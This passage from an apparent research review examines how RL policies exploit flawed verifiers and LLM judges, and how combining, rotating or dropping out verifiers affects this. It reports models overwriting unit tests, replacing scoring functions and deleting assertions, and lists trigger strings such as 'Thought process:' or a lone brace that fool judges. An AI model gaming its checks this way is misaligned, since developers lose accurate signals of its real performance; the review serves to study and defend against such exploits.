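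A new search still found strings that fooled the hardened judges 8.75% to 31% of the time. The policies in these runs either never produced those strings or produced them too rarely for training to reinforce them. Hardening the judges helped, but the improvement might not last with longer training or a stronger policy.

### When the judge follows a rubric

When a task has no single right answer, developers often have a judge mark each response against a rubric, a list of criteria, and add up the results. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared such marks with those of stronger models. Gupta and Joshi report that a weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of the unmet criteria on medical questions and 19.8% on science questions.

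During training with the weak medical judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the policy had not really met grew from 39% to 65%, so less and less of the policy's apparent progress was real. The share did not grow this way with a stronger judge. These shares are much higher than the false positive rate because they exclude everything the judge rejected.

A stronger judge solved only part of the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues asked three leading models to compare the untrained policy with the one trained using the strong judge. The models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when they were not. The trained policy met more of the rubric's criteria but got worse in ways the rubric did not cover, such as factual precision, relevance and conciseness.

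*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that the gains were mostly in criteria that reward completeness or the presence of particular content. A policy can meet these criteria by adding material, much as Arunkumar and colleagues' policies padded their explanations. If the rubric has no penalty for irrelevant or inaccurate additions, even a judge that applies it perfectly will reward them. But this conclusion relies on the judgments made without the rubric, which also came from language models.

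### Reports from production training

Most of the evidence from the labs that train the leading models concerns policies that interfere with the verifier. Helff and colleagues cite reports from OpenAI researchers and the evaluation organization METR of models that overwrote unit tests, replaced scoring functions, deleted assertions or ended a program early in order to pass. Anthropic researchers studied the wider consequences in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). According to Rajan's summary of this line of research, models that learn to exploit production coding environments can go on to misbehave in other settings.

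These reports show that exploits arise outside small experiments with planted errors, but they are weaker evidence about verifiers that the policy cannot alter. A policy that overwrites a test can reuse that method on any task with the same access, whereas a program that happens to pass an incomplete test may help only once. Zhang also notes that the false positives in the MBPP experiment were honest-looking attempts and lacked the cheating that seems to matter for the spread of misbehavior.

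### Which natural errors policies exploited

The table sorts the cases by what happened when a policy trained against the error.

| Verifier and error | Same trick works on most prompts? | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP tests accept some wrong programs | No | Not exploited in 400 to 800 steps |
| Puzzle checker accepts lists of names | Yes | Exploited from about step 250 |
| Qwen2.5-72B judge accepts generic openers | Yes | Exploited, with collapse |
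| Judge in *AdvJudge-Zero* accepts empty outputs | Yes | Collapse in 5 of 10 runs |
| Weak medical judge credits unmet criteria | Unclear | Wrong share of new credit rose from 39% to 65% |
| Rubric omits relevance and accuracy | Probably | Exploited, even with a strong judge |
| Answer checker accepts off-by-one answers | Only for large numbers | Not tested |
| SWE-bench Verified tests accept some wrong patches | Mostly no | Not tested |

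False negatives from answer checkers are missing from the table because a policy can only avoid them.

Whether a policy exploits its verifier doesn't depend simply on whether the verifier is a program or a language model. Policies exploited the puzzle checker, which is a deterministic program. The policy that Arunkumar and colleagues trained with a Claude Haiku judge did almost as well as with an exact verifier, although that judge only had to identify the features an explanation cited.

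An error's reach across prompts fits the cases better, but there are too few cases to isolate its effect. The MBPP policies were also the smallest, and they could often earn reward by solving the problems. The collection probably overstates how often natural errors lead to exploits, because researchers have less reason to write about a judge that causes no trouble. Zhao and colleagues investigated their judge because a run had already collapsed, whereas Zhang committed to publishing a comparison before knowing the result.

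Coding environments built from real software are the hardest to classify as random or systematic. Most of their false positives depend on the details of a single task, as in MBPP. But on many tasks a capable model can look for the values that a test expects and return them directly, as some of the patches in Rajan's training data did. Gupta and Joshi found audits of such environments, but no study of how these environments' verifier errors affect training.

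## Whether combining verifiers makes their errors harder to learn

A developer who can't remove a verifier's errors can add a second verifier and hope that it makes different ones. Whether this helps depends on how the developer combines the two verdicts and on which errors the verifiers share.

### Two verdicts instead of one

Suppose two verifiers each have an FPR of 5% and an FNR of 10%, and their errors are random and independent. If a response has to pass both, a wrong one passes 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. A correct one passes 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so the FNR rises to 19%. If passing either verifier is enough, the FNR falls to 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, but the FPR rises to 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75%. The developer could also pick one of the two at random for each group of rollouts, which leaves the rates at 5% and 10%.

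The last two columns of the table show how often each arrangement accepts a wrong response containing a trigger when the trigger always fools one verifier and when it always fools both.

| Rule | FPR | FNR | J | Trigger fools one | Trigger fools both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both must accept | 0.25% | 19% | 0.81 | 5% | 100% |
| Either may accept | 9.75% | 1% | 0.89 | 100% | 100% |
| One chosen at random | 5% | 10% | 0.85 | 52.5% | 100% |

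For random errors and groups of ordinary size, J is a good guide, and by that measure it is best to accept a response that passes either verifier. Requiring a response to pass both is better against triggers. If "Certainly" fools only one verifier, a wrong response containing it passes both only when the other verifier errs by chance. If passing either one is enough, any trigger that fools one verifier can get a wrong response accepted.

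None of these rules helps against a trigger that fools both verifiers. Suppose such a trigger appears in 1% of wrong responses, and each verifier also accepts 4% of the other wrong responses at random. The strict pair lowers the FPR from about 5% for a single verifier to 1.2%, but it raises the trigger's share of false positives from 20% to 86%. The second verifier removes mostly random errors, whose effects largely cancel during training, and leaves the error that the policy can learn. Once the policy puts the trigger in every response, the pair's FPR is 100%.

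Verifiers with different triggers give better protection under the strict rule, because a wrong response must contain both triggers to pass reliably. If each trigger appears independently in 1% of wrong responses, only one in 10,000 contains both. Averaging the two verdicts is less safe because either trigger alone raises the reward of a wrong response to about a half, so the policy can learn one trigger first and add the other later.

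### How many independent votes a panel provides

A majority vote among three independent verifiers of this quality would lower both error rates, to an FPR of 0.7% and an FNR of 2.8%. Developers use panels of judges for the same reason, but the benefit shrinks if the judges make the same mistakes. A common measure of what remains is the number of effective votes:

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

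Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Xin's estimate for groups of eight rollouts used the same formula, but here it applies to several judges grading the same response. Nine judges provide nine effective votes if ρ is 0 and one if ρ is 1. The number of effective votes can't exceed 1/ρ, however many judges there are.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine well-known models from seven model families. For 1,000 pairs of sentences, each model decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer. The correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models provided only 2.2 effective votes. On RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses, Kohli measured a correlation of about 0.44, at which nine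 judges provide about two effective votes.

On the sentence pairs, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. Kohli calculated that a panel of independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, while fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

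Ambiguous questions can't explain most of the correlation between these errors. The panel still provided only 2.7 effective votes on 179 questions where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, and RewardBench has fixed answers. Some of the shared errors may still come from ambiguous questions on which the models reasonably disagreed with the annotators.

Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. The correlation was only 0.05 higher for pairs from the same model family than for pairs from different families, and the most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.46. Kohli also cites Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), who studied more than 350 language models and found that they agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks.

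The number of effective votes is calculated from errors on a sample of responses, so it can miss a rare trigger. Suppose two verifiers each have an FPR of 5% and share a trigger that appears in 0.1% of wrong responses, and that their other errors are independent. The correlation between their errors on wrong responses is about 0.02, and the pair provides 1.96 effective votes. A developer would reasonably conclude that the verifiers were almost independent, but a policy that learned to use the trigger in every wrong response could raise their joint FPR to 100%.

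The same responses can fool different judges. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which policies trained against judges that reason before deciding learned to write responses that also fooled a separate "gold" judge, which stood in for the true reward. These responses reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative writing benchmark. Adding a second judge would have given little protection against this exploit, even if the policy had not trained against that judge.

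### Panels of judges as the reward

Coste et al. and Eisenstein et al. studied ensembles of reward models in papers that first appeared in 2023, before RLVR became common. According to *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), such ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward models but do not eliminate it, partly because the members share errors. This is expected because combining models removes the false positives that only one of them makes and leaves the ones they share.

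Gupta and Joshi, whose search ran to September 2026, found no reinforcement learning tests of newer methods for combining correlated judges. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, which appeared in November, examines a jury of judges as the source of reward. It reports that a doubt shared by the judges led to refusals by the trained model, and that using a jury did not prevent this. The result is evidence that a policy can learn from errors that remain after the judges' verdicts are combined. These errors are false negatives, though, so the result doesn't show how well a jury would resist an exploitable false positive.

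A panel might do better if its votes were combined more carefully. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) treats each judge's score as a mixture of the response's true quality and other features that influence several judges at once, such as length. It estimates these influences from the pattern of agreement among the judges, without labeled answers. One version assumes that quality causes the strongest variation the judges share, and gives more weight to the judges whose scores follow that variation most closely.

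With 11 to 20 small judges, CARE reduced scoring error by up to 26.8% compared with majority voting. On the dataset with that result, simple averaging also did much better than voting, and CARE's error was only 9% lower than averaging's. Kohli tested older methods, which closed at most 11% of the accuracy gap between the panel and independent judges. Kohli expects methods like CARE to face the same limit but did not test them. The 26.8% and 11% figures measure different things, so they don't contradict each other.

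*CARE* also includes a test with the empty and generic responses that fooled judges in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. The table shows how often a panel accepted four of the six kinds of response.

| Response | Majority vote | CARE |
|---|---|---|
| "Thought process:" | 67.4% | 0% |
| A semicolon | 44.1% | 0% |
| "Solution" | 55.8% | 37.1% |
| "Step by step" | 57.1% | 39.2% |

The majority-vote results show that these triggers work on many judges at once. CARE made two of them useless, but the other four still passed 37% to 50% of the time. On problems that a policy rarely solves, a trigger that passes 37% of the time would earn more reward than trying to solve the problem.

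CARE's main assumption, that quality is the strongest shared influence on the judges' scores, may also become less reliable during training. It is likely to hold for ordinary responses. But if a policy begins to use a trigger in about half of its rollouts, the trigger could become the main reason the judges' scores rise and fall together, and CARE might misidentify it as quality.

### A rule first, then a model

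Combining a rule-based checker with a language model is more common in mathematics, because the two tend to make opposite errors. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used the same order as TinyV. The rule-based checker goes first and the model reviews only the answers the checker rejects, so a response passes if either accepts it.

The checker alone accepted 93.5% of the right answers that a strong reasoning model gave to DeepScaleR problems. Adding DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, raised this to 96.8% but lowered precision from 99.5% to 98.6%. By itself, the small model accepted 77% of all the right answers but only 50% of those the checker had rejected. The two therefore shared some false negatives, probably because an answer in an unusual form is harder for both to recognize.

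Huang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on three datasets, using either the checker alone or the checker followed by one of several models as the verifier. The table shows results for the best checkpoint from each run. The first two columns are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, and the third is accuracy on graduate-level science questions.

| Verifier | DeepScaleR | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct |
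|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Checker alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Checker, then the untuned small model | 57.3 | – | – |
| Checker, then general-verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Checker, then their own fine-tuned model | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

Adding the untuned model improved the result by 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7%. The extra time doesn't seem to explain the gain, since the gap did not close when both runs continued for longer. The gain was larger on WebInstruct, which covers general science. The checker accepted only 47% of right answers there, so the untuned model had more errors to correct.

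The last row of the table shows the risk. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the small model on about 20,000 examples of correct verification, which improved its precision and its recall on the rejected answers. But after about 450 training steps on DeepScaleR, the verifier's reward rose sharply while the true reward, as judged by GPT-4o, fell. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long strings of gibberish. The verifier's reward also diverged from the true reward on the other two datasets.

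The checker could not prevent this, because the model decides every case the checker rejects. An opening brace always fails the rules, but it still passes if the model accepts it. This kind of combination therefore has almost every exploitable false positive that the model has. Requiring both to accept would block the exploit, but it would also bring back all the checker's false negatives, leaving the developer no reason to add the model.

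Huang and colleagues also tried a discriminative verifier, xVerify-3B, which gives a verdict without first writing out its reasoning. When they used it in training, the verifier reward stayed within 0.004 of the true reward, and final accuracy on a competition benchmark matched or exceeded that of the other runs. In a separate test with artificial exploits, xVerify-3B accepted at most about 1% of each of the six main kinds, whereas their fine-tuned model accepted between 11% and 35%.

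They suggest two reasons why discriminative verifiers resist these exploits better than generative ones. First, a generative verifier writes out its reasoning before deciding, and a misleading phrase in the response can steer that reasoning toward the wrong verdict. A discriminative verifier decides without writing any reasoning. Second, a discriminative verifier's training concentrates on the boundary between right and wrong answers, which may teach it to ignore irrelevant features. Size probably doesn't explain the difference, because a discriminative verifier with only 0.5 billion parameters resisted the artificial exploits just as well.

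This explanation doesn't account for all the results. The table's general-verifier is also a fine-tuned generative model, and training with it gave better results than training with the checker alone on all three datasets. Policies didn't exploit the untuned small model either, although it accepted 24% of the artificial exploits that used empty symbols, not much less than the fine-tuned model's 30%, and accepted gibberish twice as often as the fine-tuned model. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policies were too weak to exploit the untuned model, but the same starting policy learned to exploit the fine-tuned model with very similar tricks.

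Differences between the prompts may have contributed. The fine-tuned model's prompt included the original question, while the untuned model's prompt, at least in the tests before training, included only the two answers to compare and an instruction to reject nonsense such as random strings. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, removing the question made a judge much harder to fool on some tasks. Comparing generative and discriminative verifiers with the same prompts and training data would give a clearer answer.

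A simple rule can limit the score a model judge gives without having to recognize every right answer. *AgentTune* (2026), a system for training agents that use tools, caps the judge's score at 0.2 if the response has no words in common with the documents the agent retrieved. A rule like this would block a response that is only a brace, while rejecting few useful answers. It would not stop an exploit that adds something to an otherwise normal response, such as an opening "Certainly".

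A second verifier is more useful if its errors have a different cause from the first's. Gupta and Joshi describe work that uses the policy's most common answer as the answer key. This method often ends in collapse because the policy's habitual mistakes are then marked correct. When the researchers also required a program to prove the common answer in Lean, a formal proof checker, the policy did about as well as with true answers (35.4 against 35.6 for one model, averaged over nine benchmarks). A habitual mistake is unlikely to have a valid proof, although the system can still prove the wrong statement if it mistranslates the problem. The stricter puzzle check of Helff and colleagues, which renames the trains, also targets a false positive that the original check cannot detect.

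### Changing the verifier during training

A developer can also change the verifier from one training step to the next, instead of combining several verdicts on each response. A trigger that fooled the verifier at one step may then fail at another. Egashira and colleagues tested this on their decimal sums by training mostly with a flawed verifier and switching to a perfect one at regular intervals.

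When the flawed verifier alone would have caused a plateau, using the perfect verifier every ten steps was mostly enough to reduce the plateau to a delay. When the flawed verifier rewarded "python", the same schedule only slightly slowed the policy's collapse. Preventing the collapse required using the perfect verifier every two steps.

The average reward for a wrong answer with the trigger explains much of this difference. It is 0.9 when a perfect verifier grades one step in ten, and 0.5 when it grades one in two. The "python" trigger that fired half the time also averaged 0.5, and policies did not learn it. A policy using ordinary arithmetic soon earns more than 0.5 on many sums, but takes much longer to earn more than 0.9.

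Switching back to the perfect verifier after a collapse may not help, because even a perfect verifier provides no update when none of the rollouts for a sum is right. The occasional steps with the perfect verifier therefore have to come before right answers become too rare.

In most of these runs, the policy kept using the trigger even when its accuracy recovered, and the flawed verifier's false positive rate still rose to 100%. Once the rate reached 100%, the flawed verifier provided no updates, and the policy learned only from the perfect verifier. With the perfect verifier used in one step out of ten, the policy slowly improved at arithmetic.

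### Changing the criteria within a rubric

A perfect verifier is rarely available, so *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) varies an imperfect one. When a judge scores responses against rubrics, generic criteria such as "well-organized" often appear on many prompts. A policy can learn to satisfy such a criterion on all of them by opening every answer with a tidy list, whatever the answer contains. Rubric Dropout removes a random share of the criteria from the reward at each training step, always keeping at least three.

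The remaining criteria are the same for all rollouts of a prompt. If each rollout had its own selection, one could earn a higher reward just because its criteria were easier, and comparisons within the group would be misleading.

Randomly dropping rubric criteria doesn't lower the average reward for a trick. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria and the trick satisfies one of them, which adds 0.1 to the reward. If half the criteria are dropped, that criterion counts half the time but adds 0.2 when it does, so the average is still 0.1. Yang and colleagues prove more generally that, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, dropout changes only the scale of the average advantages.

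Dividing by the standard deviation can make a difference. Suppose the rollouts in a group are equally good except that some use the trick. When the criterion counts, those rollouts get the same advantage as under the full rubric, because the division cancels the change from 0.1 to 0.2. When the criterion is dropped, all the rewards are equal and there is no update. The trick is therefore reinforced half as much as usual on average. Now suppose some rollouts are better on four criteria, each with a separate 50% chance of being dropped. At least one of the four remains 94% of the time, so GRPO with dropout would favor responses that are better in several ways. Yang and colleagues give a related argument based on the noise that dropout adds, but regard it as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

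They trained Qwen3 models on medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much, graded the models' responses to questions from other datasets. The table shows the average scores it gave over steps 400 to 600.

| Model and subject | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
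| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout helped in 11 of the 12 comparisons and made no difference in the other. It mostly slowed the decline in scores without preventing it. On science questions, the 8B policy's score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points from a similar peak with half the criteria dropped. Even with dropout, the cheaper judge credited that policy with 29.5% of criteria that Claude rejected, compared with 37.3% without it.

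Claude's scores only estimate the true reward. Both judges graded against rubrics, so this comparison can't detect the damage that Mahmoud and colleagues found in qualities the rubric left out. Dropout can't fix these omissions because it only selects among existing criteria.

Dropout adds almost nothing to the cost of judging, because the judge still grades every criterion in one call. Using Claude as the verifier in every second step, as in the alternation that prevented collapse, would have made judging cost at least ten times as much.

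### When changing the verifier doesn't help

Randomly varying the verifier does little if the alternatives accept the same exploit. If a rubric contains three versions of the same requirement and each has a separate 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only one time in eight, so a trick that satisfies them still earns some reward the other seven times. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which removes the whole requirement half the time. They found that this improved scores further at the same dropout rate.

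The same problem arises when a developer varies the instructions given to a judge. *AgentTune* chooses the judge's instructions at random for each call so that a policy can't adapt to one fixed version. This should help against an exploit that depends on particular wording in the instructions. But if the underlying model accepts "Thought process:" under every version of the instructions, the trigger is as reliable as before.

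A policy may also be able to combine exploits. Suppose a developer rotates among five judges, each of which passes any response containing a particular phrase, different for each judge. One phrase works a fifth of the time, but a response containing all five always passes. Rotation protects better if the exploits are incompatible, for example if one judge is biased toward very short responses and another toward very long ones.

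Blocking one exploit can lead the policy to another. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) predicted which pattern a policy would exploit first from how often the policy produced the pattern and how often the judge accepted it. Predictions from this combined measure, called exposure, were correct in all 12 main runs in which exploitation occurred, while predictions from the judge's FPR alone were correct in six. When the researchers masked the pattern with the highest exposure, exploitation started later and moved to a different pattern. Masking the pattern with the highest FPR didn't change which pattern the policy exploited.

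The relevant figure for a combined verifier would be how often the combination accepts each pattern, not how often its members do. Fine-tuning a judge on strings that have fooled it has a similar limit. Li and colleagues hardened their judges this way, and a new search still found strings that fooled them.
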